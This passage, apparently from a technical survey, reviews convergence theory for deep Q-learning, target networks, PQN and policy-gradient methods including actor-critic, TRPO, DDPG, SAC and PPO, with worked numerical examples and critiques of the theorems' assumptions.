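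Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* that analyses of this type assume the algorithm finds the global minimum of a non-convex problem when it fits the network. In practice, 625 gradient steps on small minibatches may leave the network far from that minimum. Fan and colleagues also hold the data-gathering policy fixed, so their theorem does not cover the feedback between estimates and data that produced the traps in linear Q-learning.

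### Zhang and colleagues: gradient steps and epsilon-greedy data

The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues addresses both problems. Its algorithm has an outer loop, which updates the target, and an inner loop of minibatch gradient steps with optional momentum. The agent explores epsilon-greedily with an $\varepsilon$ that decreases from one round to the next. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

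- Some setting $W^*$ of the network's weights represents $Q^*$ exactly.
- The transitions in each minibatch are independent draws from the long-run distribution of the current epsilon-greedy policy.
- The initial weights are close enough to $W^*$.
- In each round, $\varepsilon$ lies between a lower and an upper bound.

The weights then approach $W^*$ geometrically, up to a remaining error. Each round multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma + c_\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, where $c_\varepsilon$ grows with the amount of exploration. At a discount of 0.99 and a $c_\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the distance shrinks by at least 0.5% per round. More exploration slows convergence, but it also enlarges the region from which the algorithm can start. The remaining error is of the order

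$$\frac{C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $C_T$ is the share of greedy actions that still differ from the optimal ones. With a discount of 0.99 and a million samples, this is $10\,C_T$ before any other constants. A hundred times as much data would reduce it to $C_T$.

The result probably depends heavily on the condition on the starting point. In Gopalan and Thoppe's three-run example, the features were exact and the initial policy was optimal, yet two runs ended badly. The weights themselves must start near the right values, which random initialization cannot ensure.

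In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the agent also acts on the frozen network throughout a round, so the data come from one policy at a time. DQN normally acts on the network it is training, and its buffer holds data spanning hundreds of copies of the network. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this theorem when it describes DQN as "not only convergent" but also successful in large applications. That description is too strong, because the theorem establishes convergence near the solution for a modified algorithm, and the survey's successful applications, such as Atari, are not known to meet the theorem's conditions.

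### What a target network can and cannot repair

With linear features, one can work out when a target network helps, and it does help in Baird's counterexample. The features there can represent any values, so a complete regression fits every target exactly. All seven targets equal 0.99 times the central state's value, so each copy to the target network shrinks the estimates by 1%, and they converge to zero.

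The regression doesn't have to be complete for the values to converge. With the earlier step size of 0.1 per sweep through the states, copying after every sweep is the same as having no target network, and the values diverge. Copying after every second sweep is enough to make them converge. The central value climbs from 12 to about 36 over the first dozen copies, then falls by about 2% per copy.

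In the two-cell corner of the warehouse, by contrast, a single weight cannot fit the targets for both cells. If half of the updates fall on each cell, the best fit multiplies the weight by 1.188 with each copy to the target network, however long the agent trains between copies. With a copy every 1,000 updates, the weight takes about 27,000 updates to grow a hundredfold, compared with 100 updates without a target network. The target network slows the divergence but does not prevent it, as van Hasselt and colleagues observe of the same two states.

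A target network can also cause divergence. Lee and Lim give an example with one weight and a discount factor of 0.9 in which linear Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step, while fitted Q-iteration multiplies the weight by about −4 in each round. If the agent copies the weight to the target network after every two updates, the weight is multiplied by −0.8 between copies and still converges, but with three updates per copy the factor is −1.44 and the weight diverges.

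The effect of a target network depends on the step size as much as on the period. In Baird's example with a step size of 0.01, copying every second sweep no longer works, and the period must be at least 12 sweeps. This explains why theorems that assume shrinking step sizes show no benefit from a target network. If the period is fixed and the steps keep shrinking, the network soon hardly moves between copies and is almost identical to its target. Gopalan and Thoppe prove for linear features that the distance between the two goes to zero if the weights stay bounded. *Deep Q-Learning* (2020) likewise holds that a target network improves stability in practice but leaves the convergence properties of deep Q-learning unchanged. A target network can change the outcome only if the steps stay large enough, or the period grows long enough, for the regressions to make substantial progress between copies.

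### Projection, regularisation and truncation

Several convergence proofs for linear Q-learning combine a target network with another modification. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) describes two. In 2021, Shangtong Zhang and colleagues used projections and a penalty on large weights. Their algorithm converges, but to the solution of the penalised problem. Zaiwei Chen and colleagues instead truncated the estimates, capping them at a set limit. Their theorem bounds the error after a finite number of samples, up to a term for how badly the features fit.

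How much these modifications affect the answer is easy to see in the two-cell corner. Suppose every step there earns a reward of 1, so both cells are worth 100. Half of the updates still fall on each cell. Adding a penalty of $\eta w^2$ to the regression makes the weight converge whenever $\eta$ exceeds 0.47, but the limit is mostly a product of the penalty:

| Penalty $\eta$ | Weight at the limit | Estimated values | True values |
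|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 and 5.7 | 100 and 100 |

Truncation has a similar weakness. If every reward is 0 and the agent cuts off estimates above 100 when it computes targets, any positive starting weight grows until it reaches 59.4. The estimates are then about 59 and 119 for two cells whose true value is 0, and they stop growing only because of the cutoff. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) argues more generally that modified versions of Q-learning that converge under broad conditions have biased limits without good performance guarantees.

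### Lee's conditions for unmodified target updates

Lee's own theorems, from June 2026, need no projection, penalty or truncation. They apply to linear Q-learning with a constant step size, linearly independent features and a fixed data distribution that covers every state-action pair. Fitted Q-iteration then switches between one matrix per deterministic policy, just as linear Q-learning does:

$$N_\pi = \gamma\,(\Phi^\top D\,\Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top D\,P_\pi\,\Phi .$$

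The main condition is that the joint spectral radius of these matrices is below 1, so that no order of switching can make errors grow in the long run. The step size must also be small enough for the regression on a frozen target to converge. Under these two conditions, the weights converge from any starting point if the copying period is long enough or, with soft updates, if the rate $\tau$ is small enough. The limit is the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation.

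Copying after every update is the same algorithm as ordinary linear Q-learning, so it also converges if Q-learning meets its own joint-spectral-radius condition. Convergence at both extremes does not imply convergence for the periods between them. For soft updates with rates close to 1, convergence follows from that of ordinary Q-learning if the agent averages the target after updating the main weights, but needs a separate check if it averages the target first.

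The condition fails in the two-cell corner, where the only matrix is the number 1.188. For the cart stuck in one cell, whether the condition holds depends on the data. If the cart picks both moves equally often, the two numbers are 1.08 and 0.36, and the condition fails. If it moves right 90% of the time regardless of its estimates, the numbers are 0.92 and 0.31, and the condition holds. Lee proves the main results for the average update and treats sampling noise as an addition that standard methods can handle. The fixed data distribution is a larger restriction, because it excludes an agent that explores epsilon-greedily on its own estimates, as DQN does.

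### How often to copy the network

Lee's theorems guarantee that some long period between copies works, but the user still has to choose one. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) derives the best schedule for tabular Q-learning. The proof starts from the inequality $e_{k+1} \le \gamma e_k + \eta_k$, where $e_k$ is the error in the estimates at copy $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the error of the regression that follows. Early in training $e_k$ is large, so even a rough regression improves the estimates. Later $\eta_k$ dominates, and further progress requires a more accurate fit. The number of updates between copies should therefore grow by a factor of $\gamma^{-2/3}$ with each copy. At a discount of 0.99, it doubles about every 103 copies.

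The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a minimum probability $\xi$ with which the agent visits every state-action pair. With the growing schedule, the number of samples needed for an expected largest error below $\epsilon$ is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\xi^2(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}.$$

The best constant period needs more samples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. For the cart with 400 equally common pairs and an error of 1, the formula gives 16 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. The earlier bound for ordinary Q-learning gave 6 trillion, but 16 billion is still far more than anyone would use in a warehouse with 100 cells.

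The theorem is about speed, because it covers the tabular case, where ordinary Q-learning with suitable step sizes converges without a target network. Weissmann and colleagues also trained a neural network to land a simulated spacecraft, using plain stochastic gradient descent. With short periods between target-network updates, training sometimes failed entirely. With medium periods, the network learned quickly and then stopped improving, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Letting the period grow during training made it considerably more stable. These results agree with the theory, but they only illustrate it on one task, with a specially designed step-size schedule.

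### What none of the theorems covers

The table compares the four main analyses with DQN as van Hasselt and colleagues ran it on Atari.

| | Approximator | Source of the data | Fit to each frozen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | sparse network | independent draws from a fixed distribution | best possible fit |
| Zhang and colleagues | network that can represent $Q^*$, started near the solution | independent draws from the current policy | gradient steps, with or without momentum |
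| Lee | linear features | fixed distribution | averaged gradient steps |
| Weissmann and colleagues | table | any exploration that keeps visiting every pair | stochastic gradient steps |
| DQN on Atari | convolutional network, random start | one buffer filled by many past policies | 625 steps of Adam |

None of the four theorems covers a buffer that mixes transitions from many past policies and returns them repeatedly, or the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. They also do not cover a network of ordinary width that starts from random weights and only partly fits each target. Other analyses use extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, but Zhang and colleagues consider such widths computationally inefficient.

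The proof for linear TD does not extend to DQN either. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to the maximum in the target, which breaks the contraction argument even with linear features and a fixed data-gathering policy. The gap remained open in 2026. Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, proves how smooth the Bellman targets are in certain continuous control problems and how large a network must be to approximate them. The paper explicitly states that it does not prove convergence for sampled Q-learning with exploration, replay, target networks and stochastic gradients.

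### How often the values blow up

DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often its values diverge in practice. They varied four choices:

- the target, with or without a separate network and with or without a correction for overestimation;
- the number of rewards added up before bootstrapping, which was 1, 3 or 10;
- the size of the network, from small to extra-large;
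- how strongly replay favours transitions with large errors.

This gave 336 configurations. The researchers ran each one on 57 Atari games with three random seeds, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. They counted a run as a "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond that limit.

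With ordinary Q-learning targets and no separate network, 61% of runs crossed the limit. Double Q-learning, which corrects for overestimation, uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. The rate was 33% when the network in training evaluated the action, which applied the correction without the stabilising effect of a frozen copy, and about 10% when the frozen copy evaluated it.

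Less bootstrapping also reduced divergence. For ordinary Q-learning, the rate fell from 94% with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. Strongly prioritising large errors in replay raised it from 52% to 77%. Larger networks scored better than small ones but diverged more often (67% compared with 53%), although they had been expected to behave more like a table and diverge less.

Value estimates often rose above a million but usually fell back below 100, and no run ended in numerical overflow. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding one adjustable parameter to the two-state example, which made the values grow at first and then converge to zero. Baird's example with a target network behaves the same way.

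The absence of overflow is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments used Adam with a step size of 0.0001, which typically moves each parameter by no more than about that amount per update. A run had roughly 1.25 million updates, so a parameter could move by about 125 in total. Exponential growth like that in the two-cell corner was almost impossible under these settings, even if plain gradient steps would have produced it. The count of soft divergences is more informative, but it probably understates the problem because realistic values in most games are far below 100.

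Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored worse, but some ordinary Q-learning runs with estimates of around 1,000 still scored reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

### Random tasks that leave the agent worse off

Bounded values do not guarantee a good policy, and Gopalan and Thoppe tested this for DQN. They generated 100 random tasks, each with ten states and ten actions, and compared the final policy with the initial one. The final policy was worse in over half of the tasks and much worse in about 20%. If the initial policy is arbitrary, DQN did no better than chance at improving it on these tasks, because choosing another arbitrary policy without using any data would also give a worse one about half the time.

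One objection is that random tasks have no structure. In a warehouse, neighbouring cells have similar values, which a network can exploit, but in a random task, what it learns about one state is not a reliable guide to another. Gopalan and Thoppe partly concede this, writing that practitioners should expect unreliable behaviour unless the task has favourable structure, meaning that the possible limits of training lie among good policies. But they offer no practical way to check this for a large task.

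The Atari results support the objection. For the best of the 336 configurations, van Hasselt and colleagues list scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player. None of the 57 games has a score below 0%, and 21 have scores above 100%. These scores overstate DQN's typical performance, because they come from the best stretch of each run and from a configuration chosen for its results. Even so, they make it hard to believe that half of all Atari runs end up worse than they began. The random tasks show that DQN can fail often on small problems that a table would solve, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails elsewhere.

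A second objection is that better tuning might have prevented the failures. The results cannot rule this out, because the paper gives neither the settings for these runs nor the number of runs per task. Gopalan and Thoppe respond by citing their theorem that changing the replay, copying and step-size settings does not change the list of possible limits.

This reply rests on a proof that covers only linear DQN with shrinking step sizes, which make the target network irrelevant in the long run. With a constant step size, the copying period can determine whether the algorithm converges or diverges, as Baird's example shows. Even where the set of possible limits is fixed, reducing the share of much worse policies from 20% to 2% would matter a great deal to a user, but the theorem would not distinguish between the two cases.

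### PQN: stability without a target network

The best of van Hasselt and colleagues' 336 configurations had no target network. It used ordinary Q-learning targets with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. This suggests that a target network is only one way to stabilize learning, and perhaps not the best.

PQN, which Gallici, Fellows and colleagues introduced in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2025), drops both the target network and the replay buffer. It collects fresh data from many copies of the task in parallel. It relies for stability on layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input to a fixed mean and spread. The paper reports Atari scores comparable to those of Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and training up to 50 times faster than DQN.

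The last layer of the network shows why normalisation helps. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the features that this layer receives in the current and next state, scaled so that neither vector is longer than 1. Let $z$ be the distance of the layer's weights from the fixed point. An average TD update pushes the weights away from the fixed point if the average of $\gamma\,(z^\top x')(z^\top x) - (z^\top x)^2$ is positive. Completing the square gives

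$$\gamma\,(z^\top x')(z^\top x) - (z^\top x)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\,(z^\top x')^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\,\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

This limit holds for any data, however far off-policy. A penalty that pulls the weights back with a strength above $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.245 at a discount of 0.99, is therefore enough for stability. The two-cell corner almost reaches the limit. With its features rescaled to 0.5 and 1, and every update in cell 1, the expression equals $0.245\,z^2$. Without normalisation, no single penalty would be enough for every problem, because larger features can make the destabilising term arbitrarily large.

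The full proof must also account for the earlier layers, whose features change during training. Their destabilising effect shrinks as the network becomes wider, so the theorem requires a sufficiently wide network as well as normalisation and the penalty. Under these conditions, TD learning is guaranteed to converge with off-policy data and no target network. It converges to the solution of the penalised problem, which may differ from the ordinary TD fixed point. The proof applies to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas PQN's targets contain a maximum over actions and its policy changes with its estimates. The proof therefore does not guarantee that PQN converges when it is learning to act, or that the policy it finds is good.

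## Policy gradient, actor-critic methods and PPO

Linear Q-learning can settle on a bad policy because its updates reduce errors in the value estimates, regardless of how that affects the agent's choices. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, and every sufficiently small, exact step raises the expected return. Q-learning has no single quantity that its updates improve in this way. This property is enough to prove that policy-gradient methods converge to a stationary point, even when the policy is a neural network, but not that the resulting policy is good. The theorems that do prove this need strong assumptions about exploration.

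### The policy gradient theorem

Let the policy $\pi_\theta$ give each action a probability that varies smoothly with the parameters $\theta$, for example a softmax over scores from a network. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return from the starting state. Changing $\theta$ changes what the agent does in each state and also which states it visits. The effect on visits looks hard to estimate, because it depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient contains no separate term for it:

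$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad d^\pi(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The proof applies the product rule to $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$:

$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla V^\pi(s').$$

The last term is the same gradient one step later. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself leaves a sum over all future states, each weighted by $d^\pi(s)$, the discounted probability of reaching it.

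Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is also an average over the agent's own experience:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is called the score function. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams developed around 1990, replaces $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ with the return the agent receives from step $t$ on. This return averages to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so the gradient estimate is unbiased and needs no bootstrapping, but it is very noisy. Subtracting $V^\pi(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise without changing the gradient estimate's average. The result is an estimate of the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice.

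Sutton and colleagues point out that with a smooth policy, a small change in $\theta$ makes only a small change in the behaviour and the data. This avoids the jumps that cause chattering in value-based methods.

### Why the gradient shrinks

Suppose that $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance that $\theta$ moves. If an unbiased gradient estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$, one update improves the expected return by at least

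$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The return cannot rise by more than $\Delta_0$, the gap between its starting value and its highest possible value. Adding up $N$ updates therefore limits the average squared gradient:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta_k)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\alpha N} + L\alpha\sigma^2 .$$

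With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, a hundred times as many updates reduce the bound to a tenth. The argument assumes nothing about the policy except smoothness, so it applies to any sufficiently smooth network.

Ordinary networks are smooth enough only if their weights are bounded. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, show this for a network that decides how a regulator should support banks in a crisis. In one example, the network's derivative can change at a rate that grows exponentially with depth. With ten layers and weights of 2, the rate is above 200,000, and it is unbounded if the weights are. They therefore project every weight back into a fixed interval after each update. They also stop each simulated episode at a random time, chosen so that the finite return has the same average as the infinite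 discounted return.

Under these conditions, REINFORCE with shrinking step sizes approaches the set of stationary points with probability 1, if that set has no interior. Stationary points here include points on the edge of the allowed region where the gradient is nonzero but points outwards. The paper's finite-time bound never falls below $4\sigma^2/m$ when every update averages a fixed number $m$ of episodes, so it goes to zero only if the batches keep growing. Even this paper's experiments depart from its theorem, because Detering and colleagues replaced the random stopping times with a fixed horizon of 50 steps for the small bank networks.

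### A stationary point that is not the best policy

Suppose the cart passes two junctions that look identical to its policy, so it turns right with the same probability $p$ at both. Two right turns earn 9, two left turns earn 6, and one of each earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the expected return is

$$J = 9p^2 + 6(1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = 30p - 12 .$$

If $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(30p-12)\,p\,(1-p)$. This is zero at $p = 0.4$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The return is lowest at $p = 0.4$, where it is 3.6, but an agent that starts there has an expected update of zero. An agent that starts at 0.3 moves towards 0 and a return of 6, and an agent that starts at 0.5 moves towards 1 and a return of 9.

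The trap at 6 exists because the two junctions share a parameter. Suppose instead that the cart has separate parameters for the first junction and for the second junction after each possible first turn. From the same start of 0.3, small exact gradient steps first lower the probability of turning right at the first junction to about 0.2. Meanwhile, the cart also learns to follow a right turn with a second one, which raises the value of the first right turn. The return eventually approaches 9.

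### When gradient ascent finds the best policy

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a table of action probabilities has no such traps if training starts in enough different states. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a training episode starts in $s$, and let $d^*(s)$ be the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends there. Then

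$$V^* - V^\pi \;\le\; \frac{D_\infty}{1-\gamma}\; \max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi - \pi)^\top \nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu), \qquad D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)} .$$

The maximum on the right measures how steeply the return can rise in any allowed direction. When it is zero, the policy is optimal. Researchers call this property gradient domination.

The inequality gives no guarantee if the optimal policy visits a state where training never starts, because $D_\infty$ is then infinite. Suppose the cart always starts at one end of an aisle and earns a reward only after 20 correct moves, and any wrong move ends the episode. If it picks among four moves at random, it succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. The gradient is then almost zero, although the policy is almost as bad as possible. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar chain to prove that methods based on the plain gradient cannot avoid this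 dependence on the starting states, even with exact gradients.

The table shows their results applied to the warehouse cart with 100 cells, four moves, a discount of 0.9 and a target return within 1 of the best. If the cart is equally likely to start in any cell, $D_\infty$ is at most 100.

| Method, with exact gradients | Iterations needed |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the probabilities, with projection | about 4 trillion, before constant factors |
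| Gradient ascent on softmax scores | converges eventually, with no stated rate |
| The same with a penalty on probabilities near zero | about 1.6 quadrillion, before constant factors |
| Natural gradient on softmax scores | at most 200 |

Plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy is slow because the update to an action's score is proportional to that action's current probability. An excellent action with probability 0.001 therefore gains probability very slowly. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy instead of the parameters. In the tabular case, it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends only on the action's advantage, so a rare action grows by the same factor as a common one with the same advantage.

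The natural gradient still needs exploration, even though the 200 iterations don't depend on the starting states. Each iteration uses the exact advantage of every action in every state, including states that the policy never reaches, and learning these advantages requires prior exploration.

The dependence on exploration returns when the agent estimates values from samples with limited features. For two actions and ignoring constants, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall after $T$ iterations by

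$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T} + \left(\frac{D_\infty\, e_{\text{fit}} + \kappa\, e_{\text{data}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{1/2} .$$

Here $e_{\text{data}}$ is the error from having finite data, $e_{\text{fit}}$ is the smallest average squared error the features allow, and $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the directions in feature space that an optimal policy uses. More data reduce only $e_{\text{data}}$. With a discount of 0.9 and returns of at most 10, an $e_{\text{fit}}$ of 0.0001 adds 0.3 to the bound if $D_\infty$ is 1 and 3.2 if $D_\infty$ is 100. The bound still improves on the one for fitted Q-iteration, which needs a small error in every state and not just on average.

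### Actor and critic

An actor-critic method reduces the noise of REINFORCE by learning a value function, the critic, and using its estimates to compute the gradient for the policy, the actor. Errors in the critic can then make the gradient wrong, which is a risk REINFORCE doesn't have.

Sutton and colleagues found a condition under which replacing $Q^\pi$ with a learned critic $f_w$ leaves the policy gradient exactly the same. The critic must be linear in the components of the score function, called compatible features, so that $f_w(s,a) = w^\top \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The weights $w$ must also minimise the average squared error between $f_w$ and $Q^\pi$ under the current policy.

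Such a critic can rank the moves wrongly and still give the correct gradient, as an example with one cell and three moves shows. Suppose the policy is a softmax in one feature, which equals 1, 2 and 3 for the three moves, and currently picks each move equally often. The score function is the feature minus its average, which gives −1, 0 and 1. If the true values are 4, 10 and 6, the best-fitting $w$ is 1, so the critic rates the moves −1, 0 and 1. This puts the best move second, but the gradient is still correct, because the average of score times value is 2/3 whether we use the true values or the critic's. The policy has only one parameter and cannot favour the middle move over both of the others, and that move's score is 0, so the critic's error about it does not affect the gradient.

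Compatible features also give the natural gradient without a separate computation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains that if suitable advantage estimates are fitted with these features by least squares, the resulting weight vector $w$ is the natural policy gradient.

The condition requires a fully fitted critic for every policy, but in practice the actor and critic learn together. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved convergence for an algorithm that updates them at different speeds, or on two time scales. The critic's step size $\beta^c_k$ and the actor's step size $\beta^a_k$ both satisfy the usual conditions on their sums, and for some $q > 0$,

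$$\sum_k \left(\frac{\beta^a_k}{\beta^c_k}\right)^{q} < \infty .$$

For example, the critic can use a step size of $k^{-0.6}$ at update $k$, and the actor $1/k$. After a million updates, the actor's step size is about 250 times smaller than the critic's. The policy is then almost fixed on the critic's timescale, so the convergence of on-policy linear TD can be used to analyze the critic.

With a critic that learns from complete returns, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, with probability 1. With a bootstrapping TD(λ) critic, it comes within any chosen margin of zero if λ is close enough to 1. Neither result guarantees that the gradient stays small. The theorem also requires the critic's features to include the compatible ones and to remain clearly distinguishable under every policy. A softmax policy that becomes deterministic violates the second condition, because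 its score function vanishes on nearly all the data. Later analyses show that, with linear critics, on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples are enough to bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$.

Deep actor-critic methods use neural critics, which are not compatible in this sense and which can themselves diverge.

### TRPO, DDPG and SAC

Three well-known deep methods each come with a theorem, and in each case practitioners run something else.

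John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization, TRPO, in 2015. It starts from an estimate $L_\pi(\pi')$ of the return of a new policy $\pi'$, computed from the states that the old policy $\pi$ visits. The true return satisfies

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_s\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

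where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An agent that always maximises the right-hand side can never make its policy worse.

However, with a discount of 0.99 and advantages up to 1, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. In practice, TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the divergence, often 0.01, and uses the average over visited states instead of the maximum. Even if the maximum divergence were 0.01, the theorem would allow the return to fall 396 below the estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing about such a step. Practical TRPO also uses estimated advantages and solves its optimisation problem only approximately.

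Deep deterministic policy gradient, DDPG, is for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Its policy is a function $a = \mu_\theta(s)$. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the theorem behind it, due to David Silver and colleagues:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big],$$

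where the states come from the current policy and $Q^\mu$ is that policy's true Q-function. As in the stochastic case, an approximate critic leaves the gradient unbiased if it meets a compatibility condition. DDPG's neural critic doesn't have to meet it. The critic learns by bootstrapping from a replay buffer filled by older policies, which brings back the whole deadly triad, and the actor's states come from the same buffer.

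The actor also depends on the slope of the critic, which can be wrong even when the critic's values are almost right. Suppose the true value of action $a$ is $a$, and the critic's estimate is $a + 0.01\sin(200a)$. The estimate is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −1 and 3. At a third of all actions the slope has the wrong sign, so the actor moves away from better actions.

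Soft actor-critic (SAC) encourages randomness by adding the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, weighted by $\tau$, to the reward. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues proved in 2018 that a tabular version converges to the best policy for this combined objective. The tabular version alternates between fully evaluating the current policy and replacing it with a softmax of the resulting values divided by $\tau$. SAC itself uses neural networks, a replay buffer and target networks, and takes single gradient steps instead of completing either stage.

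The limiting policy in the tabular case also has a return below the highest possible. If the final choice is between moves worth 1 and 0, the policy that maximizes the combined objective takes the worse move 27% of the time when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.7% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.2.

### The missing discount factor

The policy gradient theorem multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations of actor-critic methods leave this factor out but still discount rewards when computing advantages. Practitioners omit it because the agent would otherwise hardly learn how to act late in an episode. At a discount of 0.99, for example, step 500 would count for less than 1% as much as the first step.

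The resulting update can lower the return under any reasonable definition of return. Suppose the cart chooses at the start and again ten steps later, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of picking option A both times. Picking A the first time gives a reward of 2 ten steps later, and picking it the second time gives an immediate reward of $-1$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.349.

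| Quantity | First choice | Second choice | Total effect of more A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted return | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Discounted return | +0.697 | −0.349 | +0.349 |
| Update without $\gamma^t$ | +0.697 | −1 | −0.303 |

The update drives $p$ towards 0, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. It discounts the reward for the first choice but counts the second choice in full, so it follows neither the discounted nor the undiscounted objective.

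Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep the factor in their theory but consider leaving it out harmless. They note that their proofs also work with $\gamma = 1$. But that would also remove discounting from the advantages. The version in common use is a different update, because it drops the factor and still discounts the advantages. This small example cannot show how often that mixture does harm in practice.

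### PPO as gradient ascent with reused data

Proximal policy optimization, PPO, is probably the most widely used of these methods. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then takes many gradient steps on that batch before collecting more. Each step aims to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

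where $\hat A$ is an estimated advantage and the clipping range $c$ is often 0.2. Once an action's probability has risen or fallen far enough in the direction that its advantage favours, the sample no longer contributes to the gradient.

Schulman and colleagues presented PPO in 2017 as a simpler substitute for TRPO. In February 2026, Döring and colleagues analysed PPO without using that connection, treating it as ordinary policy-gradient ascent with extra, slightly inaccurate steps. At the start of each cycle, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and PPO's surrogate gradient $g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$ equals the true policy gradient on average. As $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the surrogate gradient becomes biased, because its states and advantages still come from the old policy and because clipping removes some of the samples.

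Their central result limits this bias:

$$\lVert \nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\rVert \;\le\; R\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert .$$

Without clipping, the two gradients differ only because the new policy visits different states from the old one. If the score function is bounded, a small change in $\theta$ changes the action probabilities, and hence the state visits, at most proportionally. A further calculation accounts for the samples lost to clipping.

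A bound on the gradient follows in a few lines. Suppose the surrogate gradients are exact and never longer than $G$, and the step size $\alpha$ is below $1/L$. After $e$ steps within a cycle, the parameters have moved by at most $e\alpha G$, so the bias is at most $e\alpha RG$. Averaging the square of this over the $K$ steps of a cycle, and adding the usual term for gradient ascent, gives a bound for $M$ cycles:

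$$\min\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\alpha M K} + \frac{\alpha^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6} .$$

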